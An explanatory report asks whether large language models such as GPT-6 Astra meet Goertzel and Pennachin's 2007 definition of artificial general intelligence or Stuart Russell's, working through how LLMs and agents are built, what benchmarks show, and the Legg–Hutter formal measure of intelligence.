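# Do large language models count as artificial general intelligence? The definitions of Goertzel and Pennachin and of Stuart Russell applied

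## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine whose intelligence ranges widely, as a person's does, rather than covering one kind of task. It was the original aim of artificial intelligence research, and for decades hardly anyone claimed to have reached it. In September 2026 two of the industry's leading figures said it had arrived. On the 3rd, OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI used to train the model, wrote on X that Astra had achieved AGI (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). Neither man gave a definition or a test.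 Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the briefing, according to an account quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

Whether they were right depends on what "AGI" means, and researchers have never settled that. Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI arrived several years ago by some of the older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. Wang's online introduction to the field, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, last revised February 2026), lists several meanings of "general", including a system that can solve every problem humans can solve, one that can solve every problem a computer can solve, and one that can at least attempt any problem it can represent. Wang concludes that, without a consensus, claims of arrival are "only personal opinions". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*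 (2025) quotes OpenAI's own definition, which requires highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and another that requires the efficient acquisition of skills beyond those the system's makers designed or trained into it. A system that handled most paid work but learned nothing from doing it might satisfy OpenAI's definition and fail the other.

Two definitions from researchers make the question more precise. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, who edited the 2007 book that launched AGI as a research field, define AGI as AI systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control that can solve varied complex problems in varied contexts and learn to solve new ones (the 2007 definition). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, defines it as machines that match or exceed human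 capabilities in every relevant dimension. A machine that understood its own limits, directed itself and kept learning could meet the 2007 definition but not Russell's if it was worse than most people at most things. A machine that beat people at every task it was given, but did nothing unless given one, would fail the 2007 definition because it lacked autonomous self-control. It might still meet Russell's, depending on whether self-direction counts as a relevant dimension.

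### What a language model is

The systems in dispute are all built around a large language model (LLM). An LLM is a neural network, in effect a very large formula whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Software splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and feeds them to the model. The model calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, generating text one token at a time.

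To set the weights, a training program takes passages from a vast collection of text and, at each position, computes the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually follows. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm, −ln *p*, which is about 0.69 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. The program then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

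Predicting the next word well takes more than grammar. If a passage begins "The fast train from Porto to Lisbon takes about", a model that has learned some Portuguese geography will predict the next few tokens better than one that has learned only English grammar. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president whom Musser interviewed, argues that next-word prediction differs from other specialised training tasks because it demands considerable knowledge of the world.

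After this stage, a model continues text and does little else reliably. Given the input "Book me four days in Lisbon in March for under 900 euros," it might well produce another request of the same sort, since such sentences often appear in lists of sample requests. So developers train the model further. They give it example conversations to imitate. They have people or other models rate its answers, and adjust the weights toward the kind of answer that rates well. They also set it problems with checkable solutions, for instance in mathematics and programming, and reinforce the correct attempts. Training on checkable problems has produced models that write out long working before they answer. Models now help to train other models, too. Fried reports that Astra was the first OpenAI model for which other models played a significant role in supervising the training.

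Then the developer fixes the weights and releases the model. After that, every user's requests run on the same weights, and no conversation changes them. The input varies, and can include the conversation so far, whole documents, instructions and worked examples. A model can learn a task from this material alone, which researchers call in-context learning. If the traveller pastes in the rules of an obscure rail pass that the training text never mentioned, a good model can apply them to the Lisbon trip. It loses that ability in a new conversation without the rules.

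Continual learning means gaining lasting skills from experience after the original training. After fifty bookings, a travel clerk knows which airline's website fails at the last step and which hotels answer the phone, and still remembers how to do everything else. An LLM with fixed weights can't learn this way, at least inside the model. Resuming the training is no easy remedy, because training on new material tends to damage older abilities. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), a paper about the ground between narrow and general systems, lists acquiring new knowledge without destroying old knowledge among the open problems that any plausible AGI would have to solve. It adds that contemporary systems adapt through humans in the loop. For an LLM, that usually means developers train and release a new version.

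Software can work around this by saving notes to a file and putting them back into the model's input next time, so that the fifty-first booking goes better than the first although the weights are the same. People dispute whether this counts as learning, and the answer matters a good deal under the 2007 definition, which requires the ability to learn to solve new problems.

### From model to chatbot to agent

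A model by itself is only the formula and its weights. A chatbot is a model that has been trained further and that people use through a chat window. A chatbot answers the Lisbon request with advice, such as a sensible itinerary, a district to stay in and a rough idea of fares that may be out of date, but the traveller still has to do the booking.

An agent is a model in a harness that pursues a goal over many steps. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. To book the Lisbon trip, the harness might send the model the traveller's goal and descriptions of the available tools, such as a web browser, a calendar and a payment card with a limit. The model still outputs only text, but part of that text is a request, in an agreed format, to search for flights on certain dates. The harness runs the search, adds the results to the input and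 calls the model again. The model then outputs a request for the calendar, which shows a meeting on the Friday, so its next search request moves the trip by a day. When a hotel sells out halfway through, the model picks another. The harness saves the choices so far to a file, in case the input grows too long, and may ask the traveller to confirm before it pays. The loop ends when the model outputs a message that the booking is complete, or when the harness reaches a limit on time or money.

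In OpenAI's demonstration video, according to Fried, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while also searching for food and booking a tennis court. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that such tasks bear on the AGI question because the model has to keep pursuing a goal across many decisions, corrections and tool calls, whereas a chatbot only has to answer a single prompt.

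Much therefore depends on whether "language model" means the weights or the agent. *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a survey, finds almost unanimous agreement on some features of AGI, including autonomous, goal-driven learning and action, and a memory that accumulates information for later tasks. The weights alone fall short on both almost by definition. An agent has some version of each, though partly because of software that people wrote around the model (the harness). The agent's limits can also come from the harness, so if it always stops before paying, a rule there may be the only cause.

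### Narrow AI and benchmarks

The flight-search engine that the agent consults is narrow AI, a system for one kind of task. It finds the cheapest route faster than any person but cannot write an email to the hotel. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the introduction to their 2007 book, gave chess, medical diagnosis, driving and theorem-proving as examples of narrow AI, and granted that some narrow programs were extremely successful. A system can be highly skilled without being general, as in Musser's example of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate.

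A program's name does not settle the matter either. The General Problem Solver, an early AI program, broke a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals until simple rules could handle them. It solved sums in which letters stand for digits, and the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. Pennachin and Goertzel denied that these were really general problems, because the program did no learning.

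Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. OSWorld 2.0 measures how well a model operates a computer. According to Business Standard, Astra scored 72.6 per cent on it and took about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 per cent and took 75 minutes. Astra scored 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests the automation of workflows with many steps. All three benchmarks sample something like office work, but Astra's scores on them differ by as much as 31 points, so none of them can stand in for office work as a whole. Wang also warns that claims that a system has some capability often rest on one demonstration rather than on proficiency across most cases.

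Scoring rules can also leave out how much help the system needed. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg about asking GPT-5.6 to move some old iTunes playlists to Spotify. The model succeeded, but Halperin had to "sit there babysitting it for three hours". A benchmark that checked only the finished playlists would record a success, but the three hours of supervision matter more under a definition that requires autonomous self-control.

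The harness can change a score drastically. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that puts an agent in an unfamiliar game-like environment with no instructions, so the agent must work out both the rules and the aim. To keep comparisons between companies fair, the standard test from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, wipes the model's internal reasoning after every move. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that test. It scored 99.9 per cent in a custom setup that kept its reasoning between moves, and Business Standard reports that both runs used the same model. The lower score is the better guide to how Astra compares with its rivals under equal conditions, and the higher one to what an agent using Astra can do with a harness that suits it.

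### The order of work

Once the terms are defined, answering the question takes three steps in a fixed order. The first is to settle what the definitions mean. Both contain vague phrases, such as "reasonable degree" and "relevant dimension", and anyone who interprets them after seeing the results can reach whatever answer they like. The second is to state, for each clause, an observation that would count for or against it. The third is to specify the system being judged. "GPT-6 Astra" could mean the weights, the chatbot, or an agent in a particular harness with particular tools and permissions, and the gap on ARC-AGI-3 is reason enough to say which.

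The report then checks the evidence against each definition, clause by clause. The 2007 definition joins its requirements with "and", so brilliant mathematics cannot make up for missing self-control. Russell's definition applies to "every" relevant dimension, so a system fails it if people remain clearly ahead in even one. The report ends with a separate verdict for each definition, and the two may well differ.

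## The 2007 definition of Goertzel and Pennachin

### Where the term came from

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" is older than the book that made it popular. The researcher Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 conference paper on nanotechnology and international security. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes his definition in its briefing *AGI*. Gubrud meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that could stand in for human intelligence in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". He compared machines with people in both brainpower and the jobs they could take over, and the 2007 definition makes neither comparison.

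Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only years later. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel (2011) recalls that in about 2002 he and Pennachin were editing a book on ways to build AI with broad abilities, with the provisional title "Real AI". He thought this too provocative because narrow AI is also real AI, as he told Muehlhauser (2013) in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel didn't love the term, but he found nothing better.

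The obvious alternative was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil used. Goertzel disliked its opposite, "weak AI", because he thought it needlessly insulted programs such as the chess computer Deep Blue. Philosophers already used "strong AI" for a different idea, that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. An advantage of "general" was that it recalled the *g* factor, the general mental ability that psychologists infer from the way people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. But he conceded that the word was awkward, because no real intelligence is totally general.

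According to Wang, the editors began work on the book in 2001 and it came out in 2006, though its copyright date is 2007. In 2006, Goertzel and the futurist Bruce Klein held the first AGI workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, which about 40 researchers attended. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that the workshop made him realise how many researchers had been pursuing general AI in private to protect their reputations. Annual conferences followed from 2008, then a journal and a society. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed.

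### What the editors were reacting against

By the early 1970s AI research had made little progress toward its original aim, and most of the field turned to specific problems. In the book's chapter on Novamente, an AI system they were building, Goertzel and Pennachin argued that this shift had changed the meaning of "intelligence" in computing to the ability to do a single task that requires intelligence in a person, such as chess or calculus. Without narrow AI, they wrote, nobody would need the word "general", because human intelligence is already general.

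Many researchers defended narrow work on the grounds that solutions to enough separate problems would add up to a mind. Pennachin and Goertzel granted that this was partly true, but objected that the best way to build one aspect of a mind in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it inside a complete system, so the parts won't fit together. They also complained that colleagues treated general AI like a perpetual motion machine, arguing that physics rules out perpetual motion but no known science rules out AGI.

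Goertzel and Pennachin avoided pure theory and wanted AGI research to lead to working software, but they didn't make their own engineering preferences part of the definition. They held that intelligence is "about what, not how", and accepted that AGI might come from "methods totally unrelated to those described here". An LLM therefore can't fail the 2007 definition merely because its makers trained it to predict text.

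### The wording, clause by clause

Goertzel and Pennachin give their definition in the preface, after warning that general intelligence is "not a fully well-defined term". They define AGI, "loosely speaking", as AI systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve "a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts". These systems can also learn to solve new problems that "they didn't know about at the time of their creation".

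The definition has four requirements: self-understanding, autonomous self-control, the ability to solve varied complex problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve new ones. Goertzel and Pennachin gave no test for any of them and did not say how much of each is enough. The definition requires only a "reasonable degree" of self-understanding and self-control, so a system can qualify with imperfect versions of both. The two requirements about problems have no such qualifier, although "complex" and "variety" are also open to interpretation. The definition makes no comparison with human beings.

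Where the preface's wording is vague, the chapters that the editors wrote together are the best guide to what they meant. These chapters can't override the preface, because the editors deliberately left each contributor free to choose a concept of intelligence.

The Novamente chapter supports a practical meaning of "self-understanding", in which a system understands itself if it has a fairly accurate picture of what it is and what it can do, and uses that picture. According to the chapter, a general intelligence has to build up a "pragmatic understanding of itself and the world" that isn't tied to one context or task. The editors' theory of mind also includes a "self" structure, in which part of the system's network of patterns forms a rough image of the whole network. On this reading, a booking agent that knew it often misread time zones, and double-checked flight times for that reason,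 would have some self-understanding whether or not it felt anything. One passage does suggest consciousness, because Pennachin and Goertzel describe the aim as a program that controls itself "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions", but the preface doesn't mention feelings.

Pennachin and Goertzel's criticism of other projects helps clarify what they meant by autonomy. They thought that SOAR, Allen Newell's attempt to model human thought in one program, lacked "a real autonomy or self-understanding" and was a "disembodied problem-solving tool", though they didn't call it a failure. As the Novamente chapter describes, developers can give a system fixed control schemata, which are procedures for deciding what to do when. The Novamente team did this when they used their software to analyse biological data, but they believed that it would never develop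 much general intelligence this way. To achieve that, they thought people should instead supply general goals and let the system learn its own control schemata from experience.

So the editors had no objection to goals that come from outside, as long as the system itself controls how it reaches them. An agent is not disqualified because someone asked it to book a trip, but it would have a weaker claim if the programmers of its harness had scripted each step.

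Goertzel and Pennachin relied on Goertzel's earlier definition of intelligence, "the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments", to cover varied problems in varied contexts, and they stressed the plurals. A chess program doesn't qualify, and neither does a program that only looks for patterns in consumer databases. A program that deals brilliantly with a miniature world built by researchers doesn't qualify either, unless that world is far richer than any Goertzel and Pennachin knew of. A general system must also carry knowledge over from one context to another, so a bundle of specialist programs that shared no knowledge would fall short, however many tasks it covered.

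Goertzel and Pennachin treated generality as a matter of degree and defined it semi-formally. A system is fully general at complexity *N* if it can achieve any goal of complexity *N* in any environment of complexity *N*. People are fully general only when *N* is small, because they can solve any reasonably simple problem but depend on specialised abilities for harder ones. For example, human vision handles enormously complex scenes, but people are bad at proving randomly generated theorems. Most people also estimate probabilities poorly in the abstract, and much better when the same problem is presented as a familiar social situation. Goertzel and Pennachin expected any useful general intelligence to have a similar mixture of general and specialised abilities. Under the 2007 definition, a system with uneven abilities can therefore still be an AGI, as long as it has some general competence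 outside its specialities.

The learning clause is harder to interpret, because the editors didn't say whether the learning has to last. If it doesn't, in-context learning is enough, even though the LLM loses the new skill when the conversation ends. The clause allows either reading, but judging by their other writing, the editors probably wanted learning that lasts. Pennachin and Goertzel list getting better at novel kinds of problem with experience among the abilities of an AGI, and they wanted learning to be incremental, so that skills already acquired lead to harder ones. They compared a newly built Novamente to an infant, which has the raw materials of thought but little idea how to use them until it interacts with the world and other minds. Peter Voss, who contributed a chapter to the book, wanted a system that "can improve its own cognitive ability through self-directed learning",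 in a definition that Legg and Hutter (2007) reprinted in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*.

The word "creation" is also hard to apply to LLMs. The editors were thinking of a program that would do most of its learning after its makers switched it on, whereas an LLM does most of its learning before anyone uses it. If training is part of its creation, only what it learns afterwards can satisfy the clause. If creation ends when the developers start the training run, everything the model absorbed from text counts as learning. That would make the clause so easy for LLMs to meet that it is nearly empty, which is a good reason to prefer the first reading.

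In the Novamente chapter, Goertzel and Pennachin went further than in the preface. They believed that to demonstrate AGI, a system must be a coherent, self-perceiving and self-controlling whole, must modify and improve itself by analysing its own performance, and must interact richly with other minds and learn from them. They also imagined a system that would study its own source code and make itself smarter, though they put this "some distance in the future". If AGI required self-modification, a model with fixed weights would be unlikely to qualify. But they were arguing for a particular design in this chapter, whereas in the preface they were naming a whole field. The list is therefore better evidence of what they meant by self-control and learning than of a fifth requirement.

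### Why not "human-level"?

While the book was being prepared, other researchers began to hold workshops whose titles mentioned "Human-Level Intelligence". Goertzel and Pennachin welcomed the workshops but thought the name was poor. People are much better at some tasks than at others, so there is no single human level for a machine to reach. The comparison is even harder when a system's design has little in common with the brain, as was true of many designs in the book.

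Goertzel and Pennachin had similar doubts about particular tests. In the Turing test, a program has to pass for a person in a typed conversation. They considered passing it sufficient for general intelligence but not necessary, since a program without a body has no reason to talk convincingly about ageing or having the flu. People would fail a reverse test in which they had to imitate a computer, because they can't imitate even a pocket calculator without long delays. Goertzel and Pennachin also doubted IQ tests, which work fairly well within one culture but much worse across cultures, since AI programs may differ from one another as much as animal species do.

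The definition sets no human standard, so it leaves open what counts as a "reasonable" degree or a "complex" problem. When the editors needed a reference point, they used humans. They described AGI as roughly analogous to what the *g* factor is supposed to measure in humans, and wanted it to solve problems across domains "in the same sense that a human can". That phrase describes the kind of ability, not how much of it is required. Goertzel still rejects a human threshold. "The human level is an arbitrary point," he told Musser in a September 2026 interview, where he also said that GPT-6 Astra lacked a creative spark.

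### The mathematical ideal

The editors, Goertzel and Pennachin, pointed to a mathematical standard rather than a human one. They praised the chapters by Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber for "a conceptually meaningful formalization of the ultimate goal of AGI work", but granted that the mathematics was not a practical guide to building anything. Hutter's chapter concerns AIXI, an imaginary agent with unlimited computing power that makes the best possible use of its experience in any environment.

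Legg and Hutter used the theory behind AIXI to define a scale on which any agent has a score. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, April 2006) gave a short version, and *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gave the full one. Legg and Hutter began by looking for what existing definitions of intelligence had in common, and settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which is very close to Goertzel's complex goals in complex environments.

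To make it precise, they let an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1. The agent's aim is always to collect reward, but the environment determines what earns it, so a reward can stand for winning a game or for booking the right hotel. Nobody tells the agent which environment it is in. It has to work that out from what comes back. Its universal intelligence is then

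Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E.

The symbols have these meanings:

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that takes the whole history so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose rules a computer could calculate and whose rewards never total more than 1.
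- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment over an unlimited future. It lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer.
- Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit in its description. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. A more elaborate formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but nobody setting an intelligence test would accept 58.

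A toy version with only two environments shows how the sum works. In the first, the agent chooses left or right on each turn, and left pays 1/2 on turn one, 1/4 on turn two, 1/8 on turn three and so on. Suppose its shortest description takes 3 bits, for a weight of 1/8. The second is a game of chess that pays 1 for a win, with a description of 10 bits and a weight of 1/1,024. (A real description of chess would be far longer.)

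A chess specialist always wins at chess but can output only chess moves, so it earns nothing in the left-right game. Its score is 0 × 1/8 + 1 × 1/1,024, or about 0.001. A simple learner tries right first, earns nothing, then always goes left and earns 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + …, which sums to 1/2. If it wins one chess game in ten, its score is 0.5 × 1/8 + 0.1 × 1/1,024, or about 0.063. The learner scores about 64 times as high as the specialist despite being much worse at chess. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards.

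No one can calculate an agent's true score, because there is no general way to calculate K. Proving that a program is the shortest description of an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all such programs. A longer search may find a shorter description, but there is no general way to know when to stop. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable" and try to approximate it. Legg and Hutter had suggested doing this by generating random programs, treating each as an environment, testing the agent in a large sample of them, and weighting its results by program length.

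The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This objection matters because the learner's lead in the toy sum came almost entirely from the weight on the simpler game. The choice of reference computer matters too. On a computer with the rules of chess built in, chess might take 2 bits to describe and the left-right game 6. The specialist would then score 0.25 and the learner about 0.033, reversing their order. Legg and Hutter admit that changing the reference computer can alter rankings and that they have no complete solution, but they expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the computer is simple.

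Legg and Hutter weren't sure that a person would score very highly on their measure, because so much of the brain is specialised for the human senses. This suited the editors' case against "human-level", but it also means that a score, even if someone could compute it, might be of little use for judging how well a machine would solve the problems people want it to solve.

Legg and Hutter's formal measure also doesn't cover the whole 2007 definition. It covers varied problems and learning, because an agent scores well only by adapting to many environments that it didn't know beforehand. But self-understanding and self-control count only so far as they earn reward, and Legg and Hutter say outright that they don't care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside. Pennachin and Goertzel wrote that although intelligence is about what a system does, certain internal structures might turn out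 to be necessary for doing it well enough. They added that neither psychology nor AI was anywhere near being able to check this. Until somebody can, a high score on the formal measure wouldn't establish that a system meets the first half of the preface's definition.

The 2007 definition does not consider how much computing power a system uses. Wang, another contributor to the book, defined intelligence as adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources, which makes AIXI unintelligent because its resources are infinite. Pennachin and Goertzel found this counterintuitive, since AIXI would solve any problem at least as well as a finite machine. They preferred to treat efficiency as a separate quality, "efficient intelligence". A program that scores 500 on a computer IQ test using 5,000 machines is more intelligent than one that scores 100 on a single machine, but less efficiently so. Under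 this definition, an LLM's heavy use of hardware therefore doesn't count against its intelligence.

### How Goertzel restated the idea

In 2007 Wang and Goertzel answered critics who took "general" to mean omniscient. According to a passage that Wang quotes, an AGI need not solve every kind of problem, but "has the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience". This is more demanding than the preface in one respect, since "any problem" is broader than "a variety". It also emphasizes what a system could learn to do through experience.

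Goertzel later separated generality from degree of intelligence, and in 2010 he published a formal definition of generality. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2012 book on the theory of AGI, Wang and Goertzel described intelligence as a general-purpose capability that includes the ability "to broadly generalize to fundamentally new areas". They added that it need not work in every environment, and that its solutions need not always be correct or optimal.

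Neither joint restatement includes self-understanding or autonomous self-control. Goertzel may have thought that generality implied them, or that they belonged to one of several approaches. Either way, a system that generalises broadly but has little understanding of itself and little control over its actions would fit the 2012 description but not the 2007 one.

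## Stuart Russell's definition

Stuart Russell measures machines against people, which Goertzel and Pennachin had refused to do. He describes this standard as the goal that AI researchers have stated since the field began. In *If We Succeed* (2022), an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he quotes an early example, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's 1957 prediction that machines would in time handle as wide a range of problems as people do.

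### How the wording has changed

In the essay, Russell used the term "general-purpose AI" rather than AGI for systems that can quickly learn "to perform at a high level in any task environment" in which "humans (or collections of humans)" do well. A task environment is a task together with its circumstances, so driving through Lisbon at rush hour and driving on an empty motorway are different task environments.

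*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, given to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, defines AGI as "machines that match or exceed human capabilities in every relevant dimension". *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, for a Senate forum on AI risk that December, repeats those words. In February 2026 Russell told the Indian Express journalist Sinha that AGI would match or exceed people "in every area" (*75 per cent chance that current AI development pathways would not lead*). Hindustan Times' *Imitation learning could give AI self-preservation instinct* reports that he told a conference on 14 November 2026 that AGI would do so "in all aspects and dimensions".

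Russell's definition changed most between his 2022 essay and his 2023 testimony. In the essay, human ability determines only which tasks count, and a system has to do well at those tasks. The testimony also makes human performance the standard the system has to match.

The essay's version is also mainly about learning. A system that knew no contract law could qualify if it learned the subject quickly. One that knew every existing subject but couldn't learn a new one would fail as soon as people invented a new kind of work. The 2023 version doesn't mention learning but still covers it, since people can learn unfamiliar jobs.

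The omission of "relevant" in 2026 probably means little. A fuller account of the November talk, Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, gives the definition with "every relevant dimension". The 2023 wording is the best to apply because Russell wrote it himself, twice, and added a footnote about its scope, while the 2026 versions come from an interview and news reports.

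The word "every" makes Russell's definition stricter than the one METR describes as common, under which AGI has to match or exceed people across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. A system that equalled people at all mental work except teaching small children would meet the common definition but not Russell's.

### Intelligence as achieving objectives

Russell bases his definition on an account of intelligence that he summed up in *Defining Intelligence* (2017) as "the ability to act successfully". A machine is intelligent to the extent that one can expect its actions to achieve its objectives.

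AI researchers borrowed this idea from the concept of rationality in philosophy and economics. Russell traces it back to Aristotle, who held that people deliberate about means and take the end as given. In the seventeenth century, the theologian Antoine Arnauld accounted for uncertainty by proposing that people choose the action with the highest expected value, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Daniel Bernoulli later replaced money with utility, or how much an outcome matters to the person. In the twentieth century, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences are consistent in certain ways acts as if maximising expected utility. One of their conditions is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

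Suppose an agent has to get a traveller to a meeting in Lisbon that is worth €1,000 to her. The morning flight costs €200 and arrives in time 98 per cent of the time. The later flight costs €120 and always arrives in time, except that its crew goes on strike one day in five. Neither airline gives refunds. The expected values are:

- morning flight: 0.98 × 1,000 − 200 = €780
- later flight: 0.80 × 1,000 − 120 = €680

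The agent should book the morning flight, and that is the intelligent choice even if the later one turns out to run. If the meeting were worth only €300, the figures would be €94 and €120, and the agent should book the later flight. The right action therefore depends on the objective as well as the facts.

Now suppose the agent can read strike notices before it books. On four days in five it finds no strike, books the later flight and gains €880. On the fifth it finds a strike and books the morning flight, with an expected value of €780. The average is 0.8 × 880 + 0.2 × 780 = €860, so reading the notices is worth €80 a trip. An agent that had learned from past trips that the crew always strikes on Fridays would gain just as much without reading anything. Russell judges perceiving, planning and learning by what they contribute to successful action.

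No machine can do such calculations for every action it might take, and no computer can play even chess perfectly. In *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), a Future of Life Institute debate with the psychologist Steven Pinker, Russell pointed out that a person has about 600 muscles, could in principle move each about ten times a second, and makes plans that last for years. That comes to trillions of elementary actions.

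Russell's standard for intelligence was bounded optimality. A machine with finite speed and memory can run only a finite number of programs, and it is bounded optimal if it runs the one that does best, on average, in the environments it is meant for. By this standard, an agent that checks three fares and books a seat is more intelligent than one that compares every fare until the seats have sold out. AIXI has unlimited computing power, so it never has to choose between comparing more options and acting in time. Russell also saw no reason to assume that human brains are the best possible design, so his definition treats human ability only as a threshold.

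This account is hard to apply to an LLM because it's hard to say what the model's own objectives are. According to the Hindustan Times, Russell said that the field tried to create rational behaviour until about 2020 and then "started just imitating human beings". In his December 2023 statement, he had written that training LLMs to imitate humans probably gives them human-like objectives, but that nobody can determine which ones or when they are active. An evaluator can instead set the objective, such as booking a trip within a budget, and check how often the system achieves it. This test measures competence but doesn't show whether the system has other aims.

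### Which dimensions are relevant

Russell doesn't list the relevant dimensions in any of these texts, but his account of intelligence suggests that an ability is relevant if it helps a system achieve objectives.

Russell excludes sentience, the capacity to have experiences, in a footnote to the testimony. AI research has little to say about it, he writes, and films such as *Terminator* have misled people into thinking that machines will become dangerous by becoming conscious. He thinks "competence is the problem", as it is for a person who loses at chess to a better program. His definition can therefore be applied without deciding whether an LLM feels anything. If it turned out that only a conscious being could comfort a grieving friend, a machine might fall short because it failed to give comfort, but not because it lacked feeling.

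It is less clear whether Russell's definition covers physical work. In the 2022 essay, he expected every general-purpose AI to have all the knowledge and skills of the human race and to differ only in body. Some would run legged robots for surgery or construction, and others would run wheeled robots for haulage or quadcopters for inspections. The jobs he listed in the testimony include cooking dinner for a hundred guests and separating paper from plastic. But all the examples he gave Sinha were mental tasks, including poker, medical diagnosis and writing love letters, and he called the result "a superhuman brain".

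The reading that best fits both is that a system doesn't need a body but must be able to control one. A surgeon who loses the use of her hands still knows how to operate. A program that couldn't guide a good pair of robot hands through an operation would lack that skill, and on this reading only the lack of skill, not the lack of hands, would count against it.

Russell's definition also requires autonomy, since he wrote that general-purpose AI can, by definition, "do autonomously everything that humans can do". Elsewhere in the testimony, he called a program built on GPT-4 fully autonomous because it could plan and carry out multi-step activities without waiting for a person. A machine that beat people at every task but needed supervision would therefore not qualify. A qualifying machine probably wouldn't have to choose its own ultimate goals, since in Russell's account people normally supply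 those.

It is harder to say whose abilities a machine has to match. Only the 2022 version mentions "collections of humans", but Russell seems to have kept the idea. In the testimony, he argued that LLMs were not yet general and used LIGO, the observatory that detected gravitational waves, as his example of what people can do. No individual could have built it, and it drew on hundreds of years of physics.

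Russell told Sinha that AGI would be a world champion at chess, Go and poker, so a standard of matching the best humans is closer to what he means than one of doing most jobs reasonably well. The weaker standard would fit his remark in the Future of Life Institute debate that people are very flexible because most of them could do most jobs, from doctor to carpenter to sales representative, at least reasonably well. A machine could match that flexibility without excelling at anything. By the stronger standard, no single human would count as generally intelligent, which is odd for a definition based on people, though it suits a definition of what machines could do to or for a whole society.

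### Why there would be no single moment

Russell requires machines to match people in every dimension, but he also denies that there will be a "single moment" when AI overtakes human intelligence. He argues in the essay that machine abilities vary too much to fit on one scale. For example, a search engine has an excellent memory but can't plan, while a chess program is very good at planning and has no memory. This unevenness has since become more striking. In November 2026, according to NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, Russell said that AI systems were already better mathematicians than all the mathematics professors, although he still placed AGI one to four years away.

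Pinker had drawn a more sceptical conclusion from the lack of a single scale. He doubted that there was any power called "intelligence" by which to compare a squirrel or an octopus with a human, and of which one could then imagine a greater amount. Russell agreed that there is no single continuum but thought that this didn't matter. He said that chimpanzees have better short-term memory than people, yet few people would choose to be a chimpanzee.

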